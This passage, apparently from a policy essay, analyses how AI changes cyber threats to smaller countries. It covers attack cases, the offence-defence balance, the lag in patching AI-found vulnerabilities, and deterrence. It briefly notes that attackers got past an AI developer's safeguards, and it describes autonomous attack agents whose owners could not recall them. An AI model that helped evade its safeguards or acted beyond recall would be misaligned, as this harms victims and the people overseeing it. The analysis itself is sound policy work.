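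Richer countries have had similar trouble. On 30 November 2026 Canada announced that it had detected unauthorised activity in government networks, apparently involving AI tools, over several weeks. Bot Mutiny's *Canada Says Suspected AI-Enabled Cyberattack Hit Government Networks* (2026) reports that one breach affected the foreign ministry's system for issuing export permits. The permits cover products as sensitive as nuclear reactors, according to The Irish Times' *Canada latest target in wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2026). The government didn't name an attacker or say whether anyone had stolen data.

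### No newly capable state so far

No public case up to early December 2026 shows AI enabling a state to mount serious cyberattacks that it couldn't mount before. Kazakhstan is the nearest candidate, but the evidence is weak. CloudSEK linked the spying group Silent Lynx to the country with only medium confidence. It based the link on the operators' use of Russian and test connections from a local internet provider, and it found no tie to the government. The group had been spying since at least 2022, so AI added to a capability it already had.

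This may only mean that it is too early. Open-weight models have been able to build complete exploits since August 2026, and a government that started recruiting operators then might not have attacked anyone yet. A new entrant would also have a strong reason to hide its attacks. And because about 100 countries have bought commercial intrusion tools, some of the governments most interested in spying may see no need to build their own with AI.

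### What the public record leaves out

AI companies see misuse of the models they host, and Bengio and colleagues note that the evidence of AI in real attacks comes from these companies' own analyses. If a government runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer gets no such evidence. The victim may find the intrusion but can't always tell from its traces whether a person or a model typed the commands. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, warned that most AI-enabled attacks will go unseen and that the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack used new AI capabilities.

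The cases that outside researchers find are skewed towards careless attackers. The attackers in Thailand, the second attacker in Mexico, Silent Lynx and the criminal with 460 targets all left their servers open to the internet. A competent intelligence service would have secured them. The known cases therefore probably overstate how often AI agents expose their operators, and understate what disciplined governments do with such agents.

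Attribution is also uncertain, because AI makes an attacker's skill a poor guide to who the attacker is. If one activist can work on the scale of a team, investigators can no longer assume that a large operation has a government behind it. They have to rely on language, choice of targets and mistakes, which an attacker can fake. The companies that publish the evidence also have their own interests. Security firms sell protection, and Lewis attributes some of the alarm about Anthropic's models to a publicity campaign meant to influence regulation. But Anthropic has also reported how attackers got past its own safeguards, which reflects poorly on the company.

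### Money and organisation

In his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, set out adoption-capacity theory, which explains who benefits from a military innovation by the money and organisational change it requires. Financial intensity is the cost of the equipment, which tends to be lower if civilian industry already makes the technology. Organisational capital is an armed force's ability to change how it recruits, trains and fights. Horowitz judges this by how much the force experiments, how old it is, and whether it defines its purpose by a goal or by its usual way of reaching that goal. Expensive innovations favour rich states, while those that demand reorganisation favour states whose forces can change, which sometimes lets a newcomer overtake an established power.

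The first three rows of the table are cases from Horowitz's book. The last two apply the theory to the attacks described above.

| Innovation | Money needed | Organisational change needed | Main adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | High | High | A few navies, above all the American |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Lower | A few states |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High for established groups | Mostly newer militant groups |
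| AI-assisted theft from weak networks | Low | Low | States, gangs and individuals |
| Long-term spying with AI | Low to moderate | High | Groups with earlier experience |

The theory explains the record fairly well. AI models are commercial products that a lone activist and a handful of students could afford, so money explains little of the difference between attackers, and organisation should explain more. Most of the attackers who kept up long spying operations were experienced. Criminals who did not need to write new doctrine or consult lawyers adopted AI agents within months.

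Horowitz's theory fits the evidence on organisational age less well. Older organisations should adapt more slowly, yet an established Russian espionage group rebuilt much of its work around AI, while some newer users left their servers open. AI may also supply part of the organisational capital that Horowitz treats as a property of people. Frameworks such as Hermes and its rival PentAGI already divide a task among agents, and other software can keep a record of each target between sessions. A newcomer can download these tools to handle coordination, but they don't supply the judgement about what to steal.

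These cases are not a proper test of Horowitz's theory, because governments that tried to use AI and failed don't appear in the record. The theory is also about major changes in how armed forces fight, whereas most of these cases are spying or theft.

### Levelling and widening together

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by combining the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from about 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise.

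An attacker's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. That is evidence that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger attackers. But only 54 of the accounts used the model to move through a victim's network, and they scored about 10 points above the average. The Chinese campaign of 2025 scored 100, although dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as wide a range of techniques. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the software that let the campaign's agents carry an attack from one stage to the next. That suggests AI widens the gap, at least until such software is common. The score measures how much an account should worry defenders, and doesn't predict whether its attacks succeed.

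An example shows how both claims can be true. Suppose a serious campaign takes the work of 15 specialists, and an intelligence agency has 200 while a small group has 2. If AI lets each person do the work of ten, the top of the range implied by Anthropic's 2025 estimate, the agency has the equivalent of 2,000 specialists and the group has 20. The agency still has a hundred times the group's capacity, and its lead has grown from 198 specialists to 1,980. But the group can now run a serious campaign, which it couldn't do before, and it could do so even if the agency used AI twice as well.

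The narrowing gap between weak and skilled attackers therefore matters most for systems that are easy to enter, such as a provincial tax office or a railway. Experienced foreign services are still the main danger to a well-defended ministry, and they now have more capacity to attack targets they used to ignore. A smaller country can face both problems at once, as the North African theft and the Mexican breaches suggest. The spread predicted in premise 2 has clearly begun among criminals and lone attackers, but it is still a forecast for governments that couldn't attack before.

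## Whether AI helps attackers or defenders in a smaller country

Premise 3, that smaller countries will be worse off, holds only if AI helps their attackers more than their defenders. A tax office, for example, could use the same AI agent a thief would use and find the weak point in its network a month earlier.

### What the balance measures

The offence–defence balance compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed with those a defender needs to stop the attack. Scholars of war developed the idea to judge when states are likely to attack one another. Withers (2025) defines the balance similarly in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the think tank CNAS, and adds that it varies with each pair of attacker and defender. For example, a gang willing to steal money from anyone needs different resources from a spy who wants one minister's email, even if their targets are in the same country.

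*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, examined how AI might change each and concluded that the subject has too many sides for a single answer. People also use "balance" to mean different things, including money spent, damage done and the influence a threat gives one state over another. Even spending is hard to measure, since published estimates of what an attack operation costs differ by a factor of about a million.

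Some of the defensive advantages on Lohn's list look weaker in a smaller country. Defenders decide which systems an attacker has to get through, but a government that buys most of its software abroad can only choose from what others have made. Defenders can also observe their own networks, but only if they have the staff to do it. The attackers' advantages apply everywhere. They choose the target and the timing, they need to succeed only once, and they don't have to keep services such as hospitals running.

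### More searching on both sides

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) summarises the answer: extra investment helps the attacker while both sides are spending little, and the defender once both are spending a lot. When both search only a little for flaws, the defender has probably missed whatever the attacker finds. But a fixed system has a finite number of flaws, so a defender who searches hard enough can find them all.

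A simplified version of the model shows the turning point. If a program has *N* flaws, and the attacker finds each one with probability *a* and the defender with probability *d*, the attacker can expect to find *N* × *a* × (1 − *d*) flaws that the defender has missed. The table assumes a program with 100 flaws and a defender that fixes every flaw it finds.

| Share of flaws the attacker finds | Usable flaws if the defender searches equally well | Usable flaws if the defender stays at 10% |
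|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 30% | 21 | 27 |
| 50% | 25 | 45 |
| 90% | 9 | 81 |
| 99% | 1 | 89 |

The attacker's position improves up to 50% and then worsens if both sides improve together, but it keeps improving if only the attacker does. A smaller country probably has software of both kinds. The maker of its web browser searches it for flaws with the best models available, while nobody may be checking the land registry program that a local contractor wrote fifteen years ago.

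The defender's position in the middle column improves late. At 99%, the attacker still has one usable flaw on average and a 63% chance of having at least one. These figures assume that the two searches are independent, which is probably too pessimistic. According to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. A defender with a model similar to the attacker's would therefore tend to find the same flaws.

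The assumption of a finite number of flaws is more doubtful. Withers describes modern software as so dense with vulnerabilities that nobody can practically find and fix them all, and every new feature can add more. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a July 2026 report from an American think tank, mentions warnings that AI introduces new vulnerabilities in over 10% of its coding work. The turning point may therefore never arrive for programs that their owners keep rewriting, even if it arrives for stable, heavily used ones.

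### The cost of covering everything

Withers thinks AI has so far tended to help defenders, because it lets them react at machine speed and watch far more of a network than people could. He describes three developments that could reverse this, but does not argue that a reversal is more likely than not.

Ordinary security software costs almost nothing to run on one more machine, but an AI agent using one of the best models costs money for every system it examines. A government that wanted to test 5,000 networks every month at $168 each, the median cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's Zero Energy range, would pay about $10 million a year. An attacker could try 50 of those networks for $8,400. Withers notes that the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen at least tenfold a year. At that rate, the government's bill would fall to about $1 million a year later, but by then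 attackers might have a better model, and the government would have to pay more to match it.

AI could also automate whole attacks, from choosing the target to causing the damage. Serious operations used to take months to prepare, which Withers gives as one reason cyberattacks played only a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. A state that could prepare them in days could time them to support an invasion. An AI agent that needed no outside instructions would also not produce the traffic between an intruder and its controllers, which is one of the signs defenders look for.

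Finally, mistakes by AI agents usually hurt defenders more than attackers. A gang whose agent crashes a victim's server loses one victim, while a health ministry whose defensive agent wrongly shuts down a prescription system harms its own patients. The ministry therefore has good reason to keep a person in charge and accept a slower response. This disadvantage is greater where few people are available to check the agent's decisions.

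### When an attack pays

A poorly defended organisation can be safe because nobody finds it worth attacking. Murphy and Stone argue that many companies have depended on this. They call these companies "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, have few security staff and install patches slowly. The companies' leaders may have judged the risk correctly, because there were more vulnerable targets than skilled criminals to attack them.

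The reasoning behind this can be written as a simple condition. An attack pays when the chance of success times the gain is greater than the cost:

*p* × *G* > *C*

In this illustrative example, an extortion gang considers targets in a small country. Each attempt costs $20,000 in skilled labour before AI and $500 with it. The $500 is higher than the roughly $140 per success that Kimi K3.1 Pro cost on a small simulated network, to allow for supervision and covert servers.

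| Target (illustrative) | Number in the country | Gain from a success | Chance of success | Expected gain per attempt | Pays at $20,000? | Pays at $500? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank | 5 | $5,000,000 | 2% | $100,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Regional hospital | 20 | $300,000 | 10% | $30,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Town council | 300 | $40,000 | 15% | $6,000 | No | Yes |
| School or clinic | 3,000 | $5,000 | 20% | $1,000 | No | Yes |

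The number of targets worth attacking rises from 25 to 3,325, although nobody's defences have got worse and the gang's chance of success is unchanged. Nearly all the new targets are too small to employ a security specialist. A falling cost of attack can therefore hurt a country even if its banks and ministries are well defended.

Defending small targets also becomes much harder. A council used to be unprofitable to attack if it stopped just over half of all attempts, but at the new, lower cost of an attack it has to stop about 79 out of every 80. It could instead reduce the attacker's gain, for example by keeping backups that give it less reason to pay a ransom.

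Murphy and Stone add the risk of punishment to the financial calculation. If the gang has a 1% chance of being caught and would then lose $500,000, each attempt carries an expected penalty of $5,000. That makes little difference to an attack that costs $20,000, but it is ten times the cost of an attack with AI. Schools and clinics would no longer be worth attacking, and councils barely would be. However, Murphy and Stone expect AI to make attackers harder to identify, since investigators rely on reused tools, working hours and other human habits. If the chance of capture fell to 0.05%, the expected penalty would be $250 and schools would be profitable targets again.

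The example probably exaggerates the speed of the change. A gang has to launder its money and negotiate with victims, and AI doesn't make all of that easier. Thousands of extortion attempts in one small country would also attract attention. A spy wants information rather than money, but the target must still be worth the effort. A forestry office's letters that never justified a week of a specialist's time may be worth stealing if an AI agent can do it in an afternoon.

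### The case for the defender

The best argument on the other side is that countries share most of their software, and so can share the fixes. A ministry in Vanuatu and a bank in New York may use the same browser, operating system and mail server. When a maker fixes a flaw in one of these programs, every user who installs the patch gets the fix. Economists would call the patch a public good, because one country's use of it leaves no less for the others, and the makers of free software don't charge for it.

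*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox, the free web browser, in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity flaws it had fixed in 2025. A smaller country whose computers update Firefox automatically gained from this work without needing a frontier model, a contract with Anthropic or any vulnerability researchers of its own.

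Each patch also sets attackers back, because it can make an exploit useless against every updated machine, even if a hostile intelligence service has been saving that exploit for years. If software makers search their own code with the best models before release, some flaws will never reach users. Murphy and Stone, who are pessimistic about most organisations, expect this kind of review to favour defence in the long run. They also expect AI to help defenders keep an accurate list of their machines and spot intruders, and think defenders will eventually have a decisive advantage in detection.

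The Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium* gives three reasons why the catastrophic cyberattack people have predicted since at least 2010 has not happened: societies don't leave human safety entirely to computers, only a few cautious states have had the most destructive tools, and defenders can use whatever attackers use. When Britain's air traffic control system failed by accident in August 2023, passengers faced chaos, but the aircraft already flying landed safely. According to the essay, defenders' tools are likely to keep pace with attackers' if governments and companies invest in them, and the greater concern is that powerful tools will spread to groups that would use them recklessly.

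Data from early 2026 fit the optimistic view. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report for the security company VulnCheck, found that the number of newly published vulnerabilities grew by 45% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The number of vulnerabilities newly known to be exploited rose by only 10%, to 495. Of 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for vulnerabilities in general. Garrity concluded that, for now, giving defenders better models was more likely to help them strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. But these figures end in June, two months before anyone could download a model that builds complete exploits.

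### What shared fixes miss

A patch protects only the machines that receive it. In 2017, Apache announced a critical flaw in a free program that the credit agency Equifax used to build its web applications. The US government warned Equifax, and its staff patched their systems within days but missed one old application that nobody had listed. Two months later, attackers entered through that application, and they took records on about 148 million Americans in the 76 days before Equifax noticed. Years earlier, auditors had told the company to automate its patching and keep an accurate inventory of its systems.

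Equifax was a large, rich company with its own security staff, but most organisations have fewer resources. Murphy and Stone cite a 2025 British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. The figures also show that even a strong national agency can do little to change the security habits of ordinary firms.

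Some equipment can't be patched, even if its owner is diligent. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in a free encryption program that let attackers steal secrets from servers. Website operators could fix it quickly. But makers of industrial control systems and other devices had built the same program into their products, and their customers had to wait for each maker to test and release an update. The updates took weeks, and never came if the maker had gone out of business. A water utility that can't afford to replace its controllers before they wear out probably owns some devices that can't be patched.

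Unlike imported software, locally written software has no foreign maker to look for its flaws. This particularly affects governments, which often pay a local company to write programs for their country's own tax rules, benefits and land law. Such a program may have been safe because so few people knew it well enough to attack it. An AI agent can learn it in hours, and the only defenders who will examine it are the ones its owner pays.

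All these weaknesses are worse where specialists are scarce. Murphy and Stone warn that if attacks rise quickly in many places at once, organisations may decide to spend more but find nobody to hire.

National readiness is harder to measure than a company's patching policy. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, rates countries on measures such as laws, institutions and training, but a country with good laws can still have thousands of unpatched servers. *The Impact of AI on National Cybersecurity Capacity*, a working paper from Oxford University, used expert consultations to identify what countries need to cope with AI, as part of an effort to create a national readiness metric. The World Economic Forum's 2024 outlook, which Murphy and Stone quote, described the gap between the most and least resilient organisations as "widening at an alarming rate", and the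 gap between governments is probably widening too.

### Finding against fixing

AI has increased the number of software flaws people find. The German news site KIberblick reports in *100.000 CVEs* (2026) that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities published in 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted slightly fewer, about twice its total for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

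According to VulnCheck, attackers exploit a steady 1.4% or so of vulnerabilities, so a small security team can ignore most of them if it knows which ones matter. But the number exploited still grows as the total grows. If 1.4% held for the whole count, attackers had newly exploited about 1,400 vulnerabilities by mid-November, compared with 495 in the first half of the year. The share also doesn't measure the number of victims, since a gang can use one flaw against ten thousand websites.

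Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) uses a narrower count, of vulnerabilities both disclosed and exploited within the same period. It found 141 in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026). The monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. Google attributes the rise mainly to attackers quickly exploiting known flaws, and much less to new zero-days. Prompt patching protects an organisation against most attacks of this kind, but the danger to organisations that patch late has grown.

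Vulnerabilities are being found faster than they are fixed, at least in the open-source software that Anthropic searches. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by 22 May 2026 the company had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to the software's maintainers and knew of 97 patches. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported vulnerabilities without a known patch tripled to about 4,460. Over those five months, Anthropic reported about 150 vulnerabilities a week, and maintainers fixed about 23.

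VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings in November and marked only 217 (0.6%) as fixed. Since early September, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. But a finding isn't a confirmed vulnerability. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines its "candidates" as every crash or hypothesis the model produced, before anyone checked it. The ledger also appears to miss many fixes, since VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and the dashboard counts 629 patches.

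The better estimate is therefore 12%, but it covers only part of the work. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco also use Anthropic's models to search their own products, and KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that their fixes don't appear in the ledger. A smaller country that runs mostly commercial software may be better protected than the open-source figures suggest.

Until recently, writing patches was seldom the main obstacle. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, says that makers fixed 96.9% of the flaws it reported within its deadline, normally 90 days. The difference now is probably who receives the reports. Volunteers maintain many widely used open-source programs, and some receive more reports than they can check. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from an Anthropic scanner as not being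 vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the rest.

### The head start

Fasano and colleagues credit Project Glasswing with letting defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar model. Whether a particular country benefits from such a head start depends on how quickly a fix gets from the model to its machines:

head start = capability lag − (time to find + time to fix + time to install)

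A positive result means the patch is in place before attackers can download a model able to find the flaw. AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at the upper end of that range. The other times in the table are illustrative.

| System (illustrative times in days) | Find | Fix | Install | Head start with a 4-month lag | Head start with a 7-month lag |
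|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself | 30 | 30 | 7 | 53 | 143 |
| Mail server in a ministry that patches every two months | 30 | 45 | 60 | −15 | 75 |
| Controllers at a water utility | 60 | 120 | 180 | −240 | −150 |

The ministry has the most control over its result. By installing patches within two weeks, it would have a head start of at least 31 days, even with the shorter lag. With a lag of only 120 days, which is possible, the water utility would be too late even if it installed the patch on the day it came out, because finding and fixing the flaw took 180 days. When nobody examines a locally written program, a flaw can go unfound indefinitely, so there is no head start.

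From January 2027, Anthropic will cut the time it gives software makers to fix a flaw before publishing it from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. It says other models now rediscover the same flaws too often for them to stay secret for three months. It will negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as that of critical infrastructure. Faster fixes would give everyone more time to update before attackers find the flaws, but if a maintainer misses the deadline, users are left with a published flaw and no patch.

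The calculation leaves out two dangers. First, attackers can study a published patch, so they may not need a model good enough to find the flaw. The trailing-edge paper describes how one of its authors exploited several serious flaws within hours, using a 2024 model, the public descriptions and the code's change history. Releasing a patch can therefore increase the danger to organisations that install it late. Second, of the vulnerabilities that Garrity studied, 23% had been exploited on or before the day of publication, and half within 80 days. A ministry that patches every two months would be too late for between 23% and 50% of them.

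The other danger is an attacker who doesn't have to wait for an open-weight model. CSIS writes that most assessments expect China to have models like Mythos already or within a year. If a hostile intelligence service already has one, defenders have no head start against it. The work they do before a comparable open-weight model is released still protects them from gangs and newcomers, which have to wait for that release.

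CSIS expects severe vulnerability in the United States until defenders have fully adopted AI, and asks Congress for money to help small businesses, local utilities and open-source maintainers in the meantime. A smaller country faces the same transition with fewer specialists. It will probably gain from AI where it uses current software that updates itself, and lose where it depends on old equipment, custom software or offices that patch slowly. These often include the systems that hold its tax records and run its water supply. Premise 3 is therefore likely to be true of most smaller countries for the next few years. The cause is slow updating more than small size, so a small state that replaces its old systems could fare better than a much larger one that doesn't.

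## The pressure on governments to acquire attack capability of their own

A government that expects its networks to stay weak for several years may decide it needs to be able to strike back. Premise 4 of the argument is that smaller countries cannot meet the threat with forces of their own. AI has cut the cost of a small attack force, so the premise now depends more on whether such a force would make a smaller country safer than on whether the country can afford it.

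### The security dilemma

Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) explains how states that only want to be safe can end up threatening one another, because many of the steps that protect one state make others less secure. Britain once needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could raid any other country's coast. No authority stands above states to enforce a promise not to arm, so two governments may arm against each other even if both would prefer that neither did.

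In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), Ben Buchanan applied this idea to computer networks. A state that wants to be able to damage a particular network in wartime has to get in long beforehand, because it must study the system and adapt its code. If the network's owners discover the intrusion, they can't easily tell whether it is a precaution or the first step of an attack. According to a Lawfare review of the book, an American operation called Nitro Zeus entered Iran's financial, transport and air defence systems in case talks about the country's nuclear programme failed.

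States also break into networks to defend themselves. Buchanan describes how the US National Security Agency got into five computers that a group of Chinese hackers used to launch its operations. The agency found information about the group's future targets and the source code of its tools, which American defenders could use to block later attempts. But spies can often use the same kind of access for sabotage, and a Chinese official who discovered the Americans could not have known whether they intended sabotage or defense.

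The United States and its allies had to infer the intentions of Volt Typhoon, a China-linked group, from its intrusions into large numbers of network devices. They concluded that the group was preparing for disruptive attacks, according to RUSI, a British defence think tank. China's computer emergency centre blamed the United States instead, a claim RUSI considers almost certainly false.

Smaller countries may need defensive intrusions more than large ones. Buchanan points out that the United States and its partners can watch a great deal of internet traffic without entering anyone's network. Canada's signals intelligence agency, for example, had more than 200 sensors around the world. A country that can't monitor traffic this way may have to enter the attackers' machines to learn the same things, and its neighbours could easily take that as a threat.

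### Two neighbours and a payoff table

The table below shows the choice two similar neighbours face over whether to build an attack force. Its figures are illustrative yearly results for one country, in millions of dollars, and the neighbour's results mirror them. A force costs $3.6 million before AI and $2.3 million with it, the same as the hypothetical small unit described earlier. It steals information worth $3 million. A neighbour's force does $8 million of harm, but a country with its own force gets enough warning to halve that.

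| | Neighbour abstains | Neighbour acquires |
|---|---|---|
| **Country abstains** | 0 | −8.0 |
| **Country acquires** | −0.6 before AI, +0.7 with AI | −4.6 before AI, −3.3 with AI |

Before AI, each country did best by making the same choice as the other. Jervis calls this a Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit. With these figures, a government would abstain only if it thought its neighbour was more than 85% likely to abstain too. AI turns the situation into a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each country does better by acquiring a force, whatever its neighbour does. Both countries therefore acquire one and lose $3.3 million a year, although both would have been better off if neither had.

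Better defences could reverse the change. If both countries secured their networks so well that an attack force stole half as much and did half the harm, a country that acquired one against a peaceful neighbour would lose $0.8 million a year. Each country would then abstain if it was more than 60% confident that the other would too. A higher risk of getting caught would also help. If the attacker had a one-in-five chance each year of a scandal that cost it $5 million, its gain of $0.7 million would become a loss of $0.3 million.

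Detecting the force itself is much harder. Jervis argues that inspections can ease the dilemma when each side would cooperate if it expected the other to. But a unit that runs an open-weight model on government servers may look from outside like any other IT office. Catching an intruder can also make matters worse, since the victim may take the intrusion as proof that the neighbour is hostile and set up its own force.

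The table assumes two equally powerful countries, but many smaller countries worry mainly about a large power. Russia, for example, would keep its cyber forces even if Estonia had none. A smaller country in that position only has to decide whether its own force would reduce the harm enough to justify the cost. In the example, if the force stole secrets worth just $0.5 million, it would have to prevent about 23% of the $8 million in harm to pay for itself.

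### Whether a small force can deter

Supporters of small attack forces think much of this reduction would come from deterrence. *The Promises and Perils of a Minimum Cyber Deterrence Posture*, a study by the Dutch think tank HCSS, argues that some small and middle powers already have a minimal ability to deter. They need to convince a great power that attacking them would have worse consequences than it is willing to accept, but they don't need to match its strength. The study compares this approach with the small nuclear arsenals of France, Britain and China.

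Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that AI would make cyber retaliation more attractive to governments, because an autonomous agent could strike back even if an enemy had killed a country's leaders or cut it off from the internet. They expect this to appeal to smaller powers that can't afford nuclear weapons, and warn that states may rush such agents into use before testing them properly. An agent that attacked by mistake, or that its owner could not recall, would put a small country in great danger from a stronger one.

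The nuclear comparison has a more basic weakness. A government can't prove it has access to a foreign network without helping the target shut it out. To be ready to retaliate, a small country would also have to break into the large power's electricity grid or banks in peacetime. If the large power noticed, it might respond with the kind of attack the small country was trying to prevent.

Even a credible threat of retaliation does nothing to stop an intrusion that has already begun. It is also a poor deterrent to spying, because a government is unlikely to black out a foreign city in response to someone reading its ministers' mail. Ransomware gangs are hard to threaten too, because they have no power grid that a government could attack in return.

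Recent events offer little evidence that deterrence works against attacks short of war. Newsweek's *The secret cyber attack war is coming into the open* reports that in October 2026 attackers tampered with the refrigeration controls at more than 700 retail sites in France, destroying food and causing fires in at least 15 places. French authorities blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but Iran denied the accusation. France has nuclear weapons and a military cyber command, and if its attribution is right, neither deterred Iran. European Leadership Network's *Nuclear posture and cyber threats* (2024) notes that cyberattacks on Britain surged over a decade even though British doctrine suggests that the most severe ones could bring a nuclear response.

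Jason Healey, a former White House director of cyber policy, told Newsweek that the Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges and the Snowden leaks left few people doubting American skill, but that attacks did not decrease and rivals hurried to match the United States. Hurel and Mott (2025), in *Rethinking cyber deterrence in a multipolar world*, consider it unclear whether deterrence has meaningfully reduced attacks. Attacks that never happened leave no record, so fear of retaliation may still be one reason the most destructive attacks are rare. But a great power has less to fear from a smaller country's 20-person cyber unit than from American bombers.

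A government can also punish an attacker without hacking back. The Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* (2025) recommends legal action and sanctions. A smaller country's sanctions have little effect on their own, but it can join other countries in imposing them without revealing any secret access it has to foreign networks.

### Warning, disruption and allies

The case for an attack force is stronger when the aim is intelligence. In 2018 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that the Netherlands' intelligence service had broken into the network of a Russian espionage group in 2014 and watched it at work. The Dutch warned the Americans about intrusions into US government systems. A small, skilled service can learn this much if it enters the right network and stays there unnoticed, but AI has made only part of that easier. A government without such a service may get similar warnings more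 cheaply from an ally, if the ally chooses to share them.

Some strategists want to use this access to disrupt attackers before they strike. In a 2026 guest commentary for RUSI, *Towards a British Approach to Cyber Campaigning*, Monica Kello and Richard Harknett argue that Britain should stop basing its cyber strategy on deterrence. They compare cyber conflict to wrestling, in which opponents are always in contact and gain by pushing each other off balance. They therefore think a state should run continuous operations that force adversaries to use time and staff on repairs. Because Britain has limited resources, they want it to concentrate on a few important targets.

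Their main example is Operation Cronos, in which Britain's National Crime Agency disrupted the ransomware group LockBit. The agency unmasked LockBit's leader and exploited the distrust among its members, and the group never properly recovered. LockBit was unusually vulnerable to this because it relied on its reputation among the criminals who worked with it. A military intelligence service, by contrast, can replace exposed servers and doesn't have to persuade its officers to stay.

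Kello and Harknett also cite Ukraine as a small force that has held out for 12 years by campaigning in this way. But Ukraine has had help from allied governments and companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, so it is hard to say how much its own attacks contributed. A country without that help would have to take analysts away from its defence to keep such a campaign going.

An attack force can also raise a country's standing with its allies. A government that brings its own access or skilled operators can trade these for intelligence, and may have more influence over joint plans. But the larger ally usually has more say over the targets, and the smaller one may share the blame and the retaliation. Chatham House describes offensive cyber tools as one lever of state power among others, and warns against treating them as a "silver bullet".

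### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

Governments have been expanding their attack forces despite these doubts. On 6 March 2026 the White House published a cyber strategy that put offensive operations under its first heading, "Shape Adversary Behavior". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026) reported that the administration would also create incentives for companies to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. The change was smaller than the strategy's language suggested, since the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) found that each of its six parts mirrored earlier policy, and the US military had favoured "persistent engagement" since 2018.

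The strategy also moves away from the Biden administration's effort to make developers liable for insecure products, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). This may be the more important part for smaller countries, many of which run American software and would have benefited from stronger pressure on its makers to secure it.

In August a presidential memorandum set up a programme that lets vetted American companies, under federal control, spy on foreign cybercrime organisations and disrupt their systems. *Going on the Offensive* (Tan, 2026), an article for an industry group that opposes company involvement in attacks, calls this part of a wider shift in which governments add attack to their defensive strategies and use it more readily. In September, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* that the Pentagon was preparing its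 own strategy, which emphasised offence, AI and closer ties with industry.

Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 proposed a new cyber and electromagnetic command. Britain's military cyber command marked its first anniversary in autumn 2026 (Vickers, 2026, *Is Britain's Military Winning The War In Cyberspace?*). In November its commander, General Sir Rob Magowan, confirmed that Britain's National Cyber Force was carrying out offensive operations, and said that Russia, China, Iran and North Korea had to understand that their own operations would have consequences. A month later the government announced £2.5 billion over four years for a national cyber plan. The News International's *UK bets £2.5 billion on a major offensive cyber warfare push* (2026) describes this as money for offence, but the plan has more than 40 measures, some to protect public services, and it isn't clear how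 much of the money is for attack.

The same pressure has increased spending on defence. A NATO official said the alliance's cyberdefence spending had risen tenfold (Konkel and DiMolfetta, 2026, *NATO cyberdefense spending rises 10X as AI threats grow, official says*). Healey's less flattering explanation for the new openness about attacks is that it helps commands get bigger budgets and lets politicians show that they are doing something. Smaller countries should therefore be careful about treating their allies' spending as evidence that attack forces work.

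### Using private companies

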